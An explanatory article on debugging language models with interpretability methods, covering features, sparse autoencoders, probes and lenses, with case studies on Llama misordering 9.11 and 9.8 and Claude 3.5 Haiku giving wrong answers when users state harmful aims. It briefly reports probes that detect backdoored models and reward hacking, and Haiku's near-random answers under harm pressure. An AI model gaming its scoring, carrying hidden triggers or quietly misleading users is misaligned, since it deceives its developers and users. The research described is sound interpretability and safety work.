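# Finding, tracing and editing features to debug a language model: how far the method can be relied on

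## What the debugging loop is and what it would have to achieve

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. When a model misbehaves, such as by stating a wrong fact or refusing a harmless request, its developers usually reword its instructions or train it further on better examples, without examining its internals. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, offers another approach. An engineer looks for the part of the network that produced the bad output, shows by experiment that it did, changes that part, and tests the model again. This sequence of steps, borrowed from software engineering, is the debugging loop.

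### The loop in software

In *Scientific Debugging*, Zeller works through the steps on a small program that should sort whatever numbers a user types. Given 11 and 14, it prints 0 and 11. Zeller first checks that the zero is in the program's memory and is not a printing error. When the sorting routine begins, memory holds three entries, 11, 14 and 0, instead of two, so the routine may have received the wrong size. To test this, Zeller stops the program at that point, changes the size from 3 to 2 by hand and lets it continue, and the output is correct. Zeller repairs the code only after this test. The code that calls the routine passes a count that is one too high, and subtracting one removes the failure. Zeller adds that this does not make the program correct, because it may contain other defects and, in anything more complex, a repair can introduce new ones.

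Changing the code fixed every run, whereas setting the size by hand fixed only one. In *Debugging*, Ko defines a failure as behaviour that breaks the program's requirements, and distinguishes it from the wrong program state that causes it and the defect in the code that causes that state. Ko also describes two habits that carry over well to language models. One is to shrink the failing input to the smallest version that still fails. The other, delta debugging, is to run a failing input and a successful one and compare their program states. For a language model, this means using a short prompt that produces the misbehaviour and a nearly identical prompt that does not.

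### Where the comparison fails

Zeller could read the code, but nobody can read a trained network that way. Chris Olah's June 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network to a compiled program, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. The network's weights correspond to that file, its activations to the computer's memory, and its neurons or feature directions to variables. But a compiled program is made from source code that somebody wrote. Olah points out in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, that training goes directly from an objective to a set of weights, so a network never had source code.

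Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Ko cites a study of bug fixes in open-source operating systems in which developers who had never read the files they changed made 27% of the incorrect fixes. Everyone who edits a language model starts in that position. Zeller argues that engineers who lack a program's source code end up working around its defects, which is much less satisfactory than fixing them.

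A language model is also hard to divide into meaningful parts. Programmers split a program into functions and give each variable one meaning, largely to help the next person who reads it. Training does not optimise for readability, and Sharkey and colleagues observe that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural components. Defects are also hard to define. Ko notes that the word "defect" has meaning only so far as the requirements are clear, and few behaviours of a language model have written requirements. An engineer therefore has to write down what would count as a failure before looking for its cause.

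### What a language model is made of

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads every token's vector and adds something to it. Engineers call this running total the residual stream.

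A layer has two halves. In the first, several attention heads move information between positions: a head working on the word "it" can copy in information from the noun that "it" refers to. In the second, a block called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey covering more than 200 papers, write the update in two lines. With x for the residual stream on entering the layer, and leaving out some rescaling:

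x′ = x + attention(x)

x_next = x′ + MLP(x′)

The MLP consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the incoming vector, entry by entry, by its list of input weights and adds up the products. A simple function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero, converts the sum into the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its fixed output vector by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so a neuron with activation zero adds nothing.

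Heads and neurons only add to the residual stream, so its final value is the sum of the starting vector and all their contributions. A last step turns this sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Because the contributions are added, an engineer can ablate a component by removing its contribution, running the rest of the model, and seeing how the scores change. The change rarely comes from the missing term alone, because later layers take the altered stream as input and their contributions change too.

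Weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers that the network computes for each input. Changing an activation affects one run, like setting the size by hand in Zeller's debugger, whereas changing a weight is like changing the code and affects every later run.

### Features, directions and superposition

An engineer can't read meaning directly from an activation vector with thousands of entries, so debugging needs units that a person can understand. The usual candidate is the feature, a property such as "this text is in French" that the network represents internally, usually as a direction. Olah concedes that it is surprisingly hard to give a satisfying definition of a feature. Defining it as any property a person can name would exclude features that people do not understand, while defining it as any function of the input would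 include arbitrary mixtures such as "car or cat". Olah prefers to describe features as the independent units into which a representation divides, but admits that this is vaguer.

Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, and the network represented "French" along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "formal" along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to it. To measure how French a text is, we multiply the activation by the French direction entry by entry and add the products. For the activation (5, 2.5), this gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5. The same calculation for "formal" gives 2.5. Both raw numbers depend on both properties, so neither is "the French number". To remove French, we subtract five times its direction, which is (3, 4), leaving (2, −1.5). This edit would be perfect, because the French reading is now 0 and the formal reading is still 2.5.

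Deleting one feature's direction leaves another feature's reading unchanged if the two directions are at right angles, but two dimensions have room for only two such directions. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks store more features than they have neurons by using directions that overlap a little. Suppose three features, A, B and C, lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only A is active, at strength 4, the readings for B and C are −2, and a function that turns negatives into zero hides the interference. The arrangement therefore loses little as long as the features seldom occur together. But if an engineer deletes direction A to fix a fault, then on a text where only B is active, at strength 4, the reading for B drops to 3, even though B had nothing to do with the fault. Thousands of dimensions have room for a great many directions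 that are almost at right angles, so each overlap can be much smaller, but there are also far more overlaps. Researchers disagree about how much superposition real networks contain, and Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that the classic evidence for it has been misread.

Superposition is one reason why an apparent feature may not behave like a part. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, list three ways this happens: intervening on the feature changes several behaviours at once, the same intervention has different effects on similar inputs, or several distinct features all seem to influence the behaviour, with no principled way to pick the true cause. In these cases, they write, "the debugging analogy collapses", and what looked like a component is only a direction that correlates with the behaviour. They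 object to many current findings, not to debugging as a goal, and they give cases that worked. In one, engineers strengthened features related to regular expressions (a notation for text patterns), and the model did better on the coding problems that needed them.

### How the methods developed

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that conventional wisdom had for decades treated neural networks as inscrutable, and named Olah among the first to try to understand their inner workings systematically. For language models, the debugging loop took shape in 2022, when Kevin Meng and colleagues published causal tracing. They scrambled part of a prompt so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored internal activations one location at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The results guided ROME, their method for rewriting a single fact in a model's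 weights.

Starting in 2023, several groups trained sparse autoencoders on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, is a candidate feature. In 2025 Anthropic researchers published circuit tracing, which connects candidate features across layers into a graph of how the model reached a particular output. By 2026 the loop was also a product, Silico, which Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises as a tool for understanding and debugging models.

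Zhang and colleagues divide this work into locating, steering and improving. The first two stages cover most of what an engineer does inside the model.

| Stage | Method | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| Locate | Magnitude analysis | Ranks components by the size of their weights or activations |
| Locate | Causal attribution | Ablates or patches a component and measures the change in output |
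| Locate | Gradient detection | Estimates a component's influence from gradients, which is cheap enough for screening |
| Locate | Probing | Trains a small classifier to read a property from the activations |
| Locate | Vocabulary projection | Translates an internal vector into the tokens it makes more likely |
| Locate | Circuit discovery | Searches for a set of connections that keeps the behaviour going when the rest is off |
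| Steer | Amplitude manipulation | Zeroes, replaces or rescales an activation while the model runs |
| Steer | Targeted optimization | Trains a chosen subset of the weights and freezes the others |
| Steer | Vector arithmetic | Adds a direction to the activations, or a difference vector to the weights |

"Steering" has a broader meaning in the survey than in most of the literature, where it means only adding or subtracting a direction while the model runs. The third stage, improving, covers the goals of the changes: better alignment (behaviour closer to what developers intend), better capability, or greater efficiency.

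Methods for locating features supply different kinds of evidence. Probing can show that a property is readable from some activations even when the model doesn't use it, and a large activation may have no effect on the output in question. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat probing and gradients as ways to rank candidates before applying causal attribution. They also report that the field has no standard way to evaluate locating methods, and that many interventions rely on only one such method.

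### Five tests of an edit

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) count targeted repair among the most promising uses of interpretability, though "not yet fully practical". They want researchers to judge such work by what it achieves outside the field. Much of the list below comes from their criteria, with the added requirement that the repair should last.

1. The edit fixes the fault. On the inputs that exposed the misbehaviour, the model now meets the requirement that the engineer wrote down at the start. Because most models pick their next token partly at random, one good answer proves little, and the engineer has to compare failure rates over many runs before and after the edit.

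2. It holds on new inputs: other wordings, other topics, longer conversations, none of which the engineer used to find the feature. Lee and colleagues show how an edit can fail here. Imagine a translation model whose training data contained only male doctors. A neuron that makes the Spanish output masculine might represent "doctor" or "male", and nothing in that data could tell the two apart. An engineer who switches it off to cure a bias about professions may find that the model now gets the gender wrong where the English sentence states that the doctor is a man. Orgad and colleagues would also like findings to carry over to other architectures and model sizes, which is reasonable for a scientific claim but more than the repair of one model requires.

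3. It has no unacceptable side effects. If a neuron really controls the sentiment of a review, Orgad and colleagues suggest, changing it should alter the tone and leave the factual content alone. The preprint of *Locate, Steer, and Improve* pairs measures of success with checks of this sort. For an edited fact, the engineer looks at the success rate and also at locality (whether unrelated facts stay as they were) and fluency. Some damage is likely wherever features overlap, so the engineer needs to decide in advance how much is tolerable.

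4. It lasts through later training and use. Steering stops as soon as the software that runs the model stops applying it. An edited weight stays in the file, but further training or further edits can overwrite it. The checklist that Orgad and colleagues offer has no such criterion. Developers do keep updating the models they deploy, however, and a repair that disappears in the next update leaves them with the same fault and a false belief that they have dealt with it.

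5. It beats the baseline remedy, meaning a fix that needs no knowledge of the internals, such as a changed prompt or ordinary fine-tuning. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers grade "on a curve", setting interpretability methods only against one another, and they cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often did better. A fair comparison puts the baseline through the other four tests as well, since a new prompt can have side effects too, and counts the labour on both sides.

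An edit can pass all five even if the engineer's explanation of it is wrong, and a persuasive explanation doesn't guarantee that the edit will succeed. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which presents a method for finding the features a model uses to recall a fact, warns that a localization can be wrong "and still look convincing", because a ranked list of features with readable labels encourages people to believe that a circuit has been identified. Engineers therefore need separate experiments to confirm the cause, since a successful edit is only part of the evidence.

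### A stricter standard

Neel Somani has proposed a more demanding definition of debugging a language model. It has three stages (localization, intervention and certification), and each applies to a bounded set of inputs that the engineer formally defines beforehand.

Localization, for Somani, requires the engineer to find a component that matters and also to be able to determine whether the behaviour can ever occur within the set of inputs while the mechanism is inactive, and whether the mechanism can be active without the behaviour. Where possible, the engineer must produce inputs that show these cases. Intervention must then remove the behaviour across the set without damaging anything else in it. Certification is a proof that the result holds for every input in the set, for example that the model will never produce a forbidden token there. Somani does not expect a proof that a model is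 safe on all inputs, nor a single privileged cause for each output. The precedent is safety-critical software, where engineers can prove that a particular routine handles memory safely even though no one can prove that a web browser will never crash.

Unlike the five tests, Somani's standard must hold for every input it covers. An engineer who draws 3,000 inputs at random and sees no failure can be about 95% confident that the failure rate on inputs of that kind is below 0.1%. That is good enough for many faults, but it does not rule out a rare failing input that an attacker might search for. Testing every input is infeasible even for short texts, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. Somani therefore relies on formal methods, which use software to analyze whole regions of inputs at once. These methods work on small networks and on components of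 a suitable form. Standard attention is the main obstacle to using them on transformers, and Somani expects that designers may have to replace attention.

The stricter standard is worth the trouble for a narrow component whose inputs are easy to enumerate. Elsewhere an engineer has to rely on well-chosen samples. A proof also covers only one fixed set of weights, so any later training calls for a new one. And an edit certified for every input in its set could still take far more work than a prompt change that fixes the same problem.

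## Two faults followed from symptom to edit

Two research groups have published cases that follow a fault from a bad output to an edit. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with publicly available weights, gets a comparison of two decimals wrong. In the second, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku starts to fail easy questions when the user states a harmful purpose.

### A model that ranks 9.11 above 9.8

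The Llama model often picks 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. In October 2024 the research lab Transluce used this error to demonstrate Monitor, an interface for inspecting the model as it answers. Kevin Meng, Vincent Huang and colleagues describe the case in *Monitor* (2024). The error suits the debugging loop because the requirement is clear and anyone can check the answer.

Monitor works with neurons, and this model has about 459,000, too many to inspect by hand. Transluce therefore trained a second language model to write a short description of each one (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. Engineers can use them to search the neurons by topic in ordinary English.

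The next step was attribution, a gradient-based estimate of how much each neuron contributed to the output. The neurons it ranked highly included some for Bible verses, some for the attacks of September 11th and some for gravity. Each topic has an obvious link to the numbers. 9:8 and 9:11 could be verses in the same chapter of the Bible, Americans write September 11th as 9/11, and gravity accelerates a falling object at 9.8 metres per second squared. Verse 11 comes after verse 8, so treating the numbers as verses could lead a model to put 9.11 higher. The gravity neurons suggest no such ordering and may be a harmless association.

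To test the Bible explanation, Transluce zeroed 500 neurons associated with Bible verses, about one in every 900 in the model. Accuracy on comparisons of this kind rose by 21 percentage points.

How good a 21-point gain is depends on the starting accuracy. From 50%, the score expected from guessing between two numbers, it would leave 29% of the answers wrong, and from 75% it would leave 4%. If the longer number in the test pairs is always the smaller one, as with 9.8 and 9.11, an edit can raise the score just by making the model choose the shorter number more often, and the model would then fail on pairs such as 9.2 and 9.31. Anyone repeating the experiment should include both kinds of pair. They should also zero several random sets of 500 neurons, because any large disturbance might overturn a wrong answer that was only slightly ahead of the right one.

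### Other explanations of the same error

The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) explains such errors without reference to the Bible. Models often split 9.11 into the tokens "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". On this account, the model judges 9.11 to be larger because it compares the last tokens, and 11 is more than 9. Both explanations could be true, since the neurons that respond to verse numbers might help compare 11 with 9. Both also predict errors on other pairs, such as 8.7 and 8.12.

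In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) tried that pair on the same Llama model, which answered correctly. The model also got 3.4 and 3.25 right. But it made the error on 10.9 and 10.11, so an association with September 11th can't fully explain it either.

Sandoval locates the cause in a different part of the network, the attention heads in layer 10. The model answered wrongly when the question came in a question-and-answer layout and correctly in a plainer one. Copying the output of those heads from the successful run into the failing run corrected the answer, and copying in the other direction produced the error. Copying the output of the layer's MLP, where the neurons are, did not help, nor did copying the whole layer. Sandoval also took the eight neurons in the middle layers whose activations rose most in the failing layout and steered them towards their values in the successful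 run, but this never fixed the answer.

This doesn't refute Transluce's result. Eight neurons are far fewer than 500, and Sandoval chose them by the change in their activations, not by their estimated effect on the output. Information also passes through many components before the model answers, and an engineer may be able to correct the answer at more than one of them.

Sandoval's evidence is weak in any case. The main results come from 1,000 runs at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token. Such runs repeat the same computation, so they amount to little more than one observation. The descriptions of the prompts also conflict, because the layout reported as failing in the main text is reported as working in the appendix. Only two of the five number pairs produced the error, and the repair worked on one of them.

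Transluce has since improved its method of locating neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how the base version of Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They found that about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour. To test this, they first held every other neuron at its average activation to see whether the behaviour remained, then held the chosen neurons at their averages to see whether it disappeared. Switching off the Bible neurons resembles the second check. The first check would show whether those neurons alone are enough to produce the decimal error.

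### Cost and alternatives

Zeroing 500 neurons calls for a test of unrelated behaviour, because removing even a few can badly damage a model. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), switching off five neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the model in Transluce's case, destroyed its ability to handle ordinary text. Perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, rose from about 11 to 1.5 million on a set of Wikipedia articles. The researchers were looking for the most damaging neurons. A set chosen by topic is much less likely to do such harm, but a label such as "Bible verses" doesn't show that a neuron is safe to remove.

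If Sandoval's result about layouts holds up, rewording the prompt is a simpler remedy that fixes the original question without access to the model's internals. Ordinary fine-tuning is also simpler, and it works well on the related problem of comparing numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) report that fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 55.06% to 96.44% on new questions that followed the same template as its training questions. That 41-point gain can't be compared directly with Transluce's 21 because the tests differ, but it does make fine-tuning a serious competitor.

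In the same study, a simple classifier could read the correct comparison from the Llama model's activations 94.81% of the time, even before fine-tuning, so the information was present but often didn't make it into the answer. Yuchi and colleagues also found that models compared two numbers in the same notation with perfect accuracy, which suggests that the error with 9.8 and 9.11 is limited to particular pairs and prompts.

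Newer models seem to no longer make this mistake. When the AI company Opper asked Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Fable 5 whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, all four correctly answered no.

### Wrong answers after a stated threat

The second case comes from Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of short research notes from Anthropic. They wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku got all of them right. When they added a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, the model got 62 right (48.1%). They call this harm pressure.

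Haiku's score of 48.1% is close to what guessing would give. If it had reliably chosen the wrong option, it would have scored near zero. So we can't conclude from the score alone that Haiku was following a plan to mislead the user. The researchers set out to find what had changed inside the model. Each failing prompt differed from a successful one only by the added statement, which made the two runs easy to compare.

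They already knew a good deal about how Haiku normally answers such questions. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked it in which year the Second World War ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. A "correct answer" feature was active on 1945. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce a letter, certain attention heads attended to the option with this feature and carried its letter forward. These heads did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Steering the feature on the different options confirmed that the model used it to choose.

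An attention head decides where to look by computing a score for each available position in the text. The position that receives information is the query, and the position that might supply it is the key. With q and k for the residual stream at the two positions, and W for a matrix fixed by the head's weights, the score is, in the simplest kind of attention:

score = qᵀWk

Kamath and colleagues rewrite q and k as sums of features and multiply out. If query feature i has strength aᵢ and direction fᵢ, and key feature j has strength bⱼ and direction gⱼ, then:

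score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(fᵢᵀWgⱼ) + bias terms + error terms

Each pair of features therefore makes its own contribution, which increases the head's attention to the key position if it is positive and reduces it if it is negative. The error terms cover what the features don't capture.

Harm pressure adds a negative contribution to the attention score. One feature, which the researchers named "refuse and redirect", is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It acts on the query side, where it interacts with "harm detection" features on the key side and lowers the score of the positions where they are active. The usual positive contribution from "correct answer" and the need for an answer is still there, but the negative contribution now counts against it.

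This can change the answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the correct option normally scores 4 and the wrong one 1. The head converts scores into shares of attention by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. With only these two positions, the correct option receives 95%. If harm detection is strong on the correct option and weak on the wrong one, the new interaction might subtract 3.5 from the first score and 0.2 from the second. The scores become 0.5 and 0.8, and the correct option's share drops to 43%. The head now carries forward mostly the wrong letter, even though the "correct answer" feature is as strong as before.

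### Ruling out other causes

Goel and colleagues considered two other explanations. The first was that the threat changed which answer the model represented as correct. If so, the "correct answer" feature should have moved to the wrong option. Its total activation fell, but it remained higher on the right option in 93% of cases. The researchers left the other 7% for later work.

The second explanation was that the heads still selected the right option and a later part of the network reversed the choice. But the heads often attended more to the wrong option, so the disturbance had begun before any late reversal could take place.

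The remaining explanation was interference with attention. Unexpectedly, the researchers found almost no interaction between the refusal feature and the "correct answer" feature. The refusal feature's interaction with harm detection was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. But a model has so many pairs that some will be this extreme by chance, so the explanation needed an experiment to support it.

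The researchers steered the model away from "refuse and redirect", and accuracy rose from 48.1% to 93%. They got the same result when they changed only the query side of some attention heads in the middle layers, leaving the feature's other routes through the network alone. Attention also moved back towards the correct options. These results are good evidence that the feature acts through attention, as the explanation requires. About nine questions still failed. It would be useful to know whether they were the ones where the "correct answer" feature had favoured the wrong option, because the first explanation might be right for those.

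Experiments on the key side gave less consistent results. Strengthening harm detection on the wrong option, so that both options looked dangerous, raised accuracy to 81%. Weakening it on the correct option should also have raised accuracy, but did not do so consistently. The researchers suggest that harm detection may involve many features and layers, so suppressing one feature is not enough. They also found that the error terms interact with "refuse and redirect" in ways they could not fully explain. Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes in this collection like preliminary results that a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

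### Why nobody would ship the second edit

Suppressing the feature restored the right answers, which confirmed the explanation, but it also made the model more helpful to people who had just said they meant to do harm. A developer might reasonably object to the original behaviour, since a wrong answer can mislead a user who was joking or whose purpose the model had misjudged. It would be better for the model to refuse openly, but suppressing this feature does not make it do so.

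The edit would probably affect other behaviour as well. Goel and colleagues saw similar interactions when users listed medical symptoms and Haiku sent them to a doctor, and when a user wanted a fake invoice and Haiku offered a template for a legitimate one. They did not measure how the edit affects such conversations. The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly despite the threats. That suggests looking for a lasting repair in the later training, although the researchers don't know whether that training created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one.

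The table scores both edits on the five tests. "Not established" means the evidence above does not settle the point, and "not measured" means the researchers reported no such test.

| Test | Zeroing the Bible-verse neurons | Suppressing "refuse and redirect" |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the fault | Partly established: accuracy up 21 points | Mostly, if the fault is the wrong answers: 48.1% to 93% |
| Holds on new inputs | Not established for other wordings or kinds of number pair | Not measured beyond the 129 questions |
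| No unacceptable side effects | Not established | Not measured; weaker refusals elsewhere are likely |
| Lasts through later training and use | Stops when the software stops zeroing the neurons; permanence would need retraining | Stops when the steering stops; effect of later training not measured |
| Beats the baseline remedy | Not established; a new prompt layout fixed the original pair in Sandoval's test | Not measured |

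## Finding candidate features

Transluce and Anthropic were each studying a fault they could reproduce on demand, and both already had tools that covered the whole model. An engineer with a new fault usually has no such tools and must first work out how to reproduce the fault.

### Stating the fault as a contrast

The first step is to collect prompts on which the model misbehaves and pair each with a very similar prompt on which it behaves well. In the harm-pressure experiments, each pair was the same question with and without a threat in front. Any difference between the two prompts is a possible cause of the misbehavior. A threat mentions harm, but it also lengthens the prompt and puts a statement before the question. A third version, with a harmless statement of the same length in place of the threat, would separate the effect of mentioning harm from the effects of the other two differences.

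Some faults appear in only some completions of the same prompt, because the model picks its tokens partly at random. The engineer can then sample many completions, sort them into good and bad, and compare the activations of the two groups. The activations on the prompt are the same in every run, so only those on the generated tokens can differ. The comparison should cover only the tokens before the fault, because once the model has written a false date, for example, its activations will reflect that date whatever caused it.

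Labels should record what the model did, not what the prompt was meant to provoke. If the model still answers correctly on 30 of 100 threatening prompts, counting those 30 as failures makes the difference between failures and correct answers harder to see.

The engineer also needs to set some pairs aside before the search begins. Reserving whole topics or templates is safer than drawing pairs at random, because when many prompts share a template, randomly drawn pairs will be near copies of the others. With 200 pairs on ten topics, an engineer could use six topics to find candidates, two to choose among those candidates, and two to test the finished edit.

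### Choosing a method

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probing, and adding complexity only when these have failed. The authors belong to Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Their advice suits debugging, where a wrong candidate costs little if it was cheap to find. The main choices are these:

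| Method | What a candidate is | What it needs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means or linear probe | A direction that separates good runs from bad ones | Labelled examples of both | The engineer can already sort the runs |
| Sparse autoencoder | A latent that is more active in the bad runs | A dictionary trained on this model and layer | The cause is unknown and a dictionary exists |
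| Jacobian lens | Words that an activation tends to make the model say | The weights, and one calculation over about 1,000 prompts | A quick look inside a single run |
| Natural language autoencoder | A written description of an activation | Two more language models, trained for the purpose | Open-ended questions about a few activations |
| Single neurons | A neuron or a small set of them | The weights; written descriptions help | There are no labels, or no dictionary |
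| Comparison of two versions | Whatever changed during fine-tuning | The model before and after | The fault appeared with a known training step |

### Directions from labelled examples

The simplest candidate is a difference of means. The engineer averages the activation vectors from the bad runs, does the same for the good runs, and subtracts:

d = mean(x in bad runs) − mean(x in good runs)

The calculation needs no training, but it picks up everything that differs between the groups. In the earlier example with two numbers, "French" lay along (0.6, 0.8) and "formal" along (0.8, −0.6). Suppose the French texts in a sample average 5 for French and 3 for formal, and the English texts average 0 and 1. The difference of means is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (0.8, −0.6), or (4.6, 2.8). Subtracting it from a French text would also make the text less formal. If the two groups had been equally formal, the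 difference would have been (3, 4), exactly along "French". The method therefore depends on pairing the prompts carefully.

A linear probe is a small classifier that learns a list of weights w and a constant b from the labelled examples:

probability of a bad run = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. A probe often detects a property better than a difference of means does, because it can learn to cancel out interference from other features. This cancellation also makes its direction less suitable for editing. Suppose that "French" lies along (0.6, 0.8) as before but "formal" now lies along (0, 1), so the two overlap. Only French affects the first number, so a good probe for French uses only that number, and its direction is (1, 0). But adding (1, 0) to an activation adds 1.67 units of French and removes 1.33 units of formality.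 An engineer who wants a direction for editing should try the difference of means as well, even if the probe is more accurate.

Probes have a good record as detectors. Anthropic reported in April 2024 that simple probes could detect when a model with a hidden trigger was about to behave dangerously. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that are efficient enough to run in real time and that detect reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. Neither result shows what causes the behavior. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that probes depend on carefully chosen data.

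### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only look for a property that the engineer has labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without labels, and the engineer works out afterwards what they stand for. It takes an activation vector x, computes a strength fᵢ for each latent, and rebuilds x as a weighted sum of the latents' directions dᵢ:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

The list eᵢ determines what activates latent i, and bᵢ and c are constants. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large collection of activations:

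loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. On its own, it would allow hundreds of latents to be active at once, with no readable pattern. The second term is a penalty proportional to the latents' total strength, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token. Raising the penalty's weight, λ, leaves fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. In this version, every direction dᵢ must have length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. Some later designs drop the second term and keep only the k strongest latents on each token.

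*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) trained SAEs on a small one-layer transformer. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. Training a dictionary is expensive, but several developers have published dictionaries for open models, and using one is simple. The engineer runs the model on both halves of every pair, lists the latents whose strength differs most, and reads the texts on which each is most active.

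These texts can mislead readers about what a latent covers. In *A Is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested latents on the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. They found feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several narrower ones, such as separate latents for upper-case and lower-case L. An engineer who switches off only one of the narrower latents fixes only part of the fault.

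Chanin and colleagues also found a less obvious problem, absorption. A latent that seems to mean "starts with S" stays inactive on certain words that start with S, because a latent for that particular word already represents the first letter. The training loss favors this. Suppose the activation for "short" consists of one unit of "starts with S" and one unit of "short", at right angles to each other. Two separate latents reconstruct it with a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs it just as well with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ, so the loss is lower if the general latent stays off. They found that changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not solve the problem. A latent can therefore look perfect on its top examples and still miss the input that caused the complaint, so the engineer should check that it is active on the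 failing prompts.

Dictionaries also depend on the random numbers that training starts from, which are set by a seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared dictionaries that differed only in their seed. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, trained on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared. A latent that appears in just one dictionary may still track something real, but a dictionary can't be treated as the model's own list of parts. If two dictionaries are available, engineers can give more weight to candidates that appear in both.

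*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in user prompts, including kinds of prompt not seen in training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. Probes limited to a few SAE latents did worse, especially on the unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and using SAEs trained on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team, at DeepMind, then made SAE research a lower priority.

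The result is strong evidence against using an SAE when labels exist, because a probe then works better and takes less compute. It is less informative about the case where nobody knows what to label. Anthropic has kept developing the method, and in June 2026 Der, Kamath and Thompson described a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE.

### Putting activations into words

Anthropic published two tools in 2026 that turn an activation into text. The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, needs less compute than the other. It improves on the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's last step to an activation from a middle layer, as if there were no layers in between. The logit lens works poorly in early layers because later layers change how the information is represented.

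The Jacobian lens estimates what those later layers do. A small change to the residual stream in layer ℓ alters the final residual stream at the same token and at every later one. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes these effects to a first approximation. The researchers averaged the matrix over token positions and over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix Jℓ for each layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by this matrix, rescale the result, and convert it into token scores with the model's own output matrix W:

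lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jℓh))

After softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the engineer reads the highest-ranked tokens, which are the words this activation tends to make the model say, now or later. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. For debugging, it makes sense to apply the lens to both runs in a pair and note which words appear only in the failing one.

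Because of the averaging, the lens shows an activation's general tendency, not its effect in the current run. It can show only concepts that fit in a single token. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mainly shows the next token. In *The J++ Lens*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) traced some of the noise to token positions with erratic derivatives. They sort each layer's activations into clusters, fit a Jacobian to each cluster, and combine the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the original directly. Other variants exist, and *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) explains how they are related.

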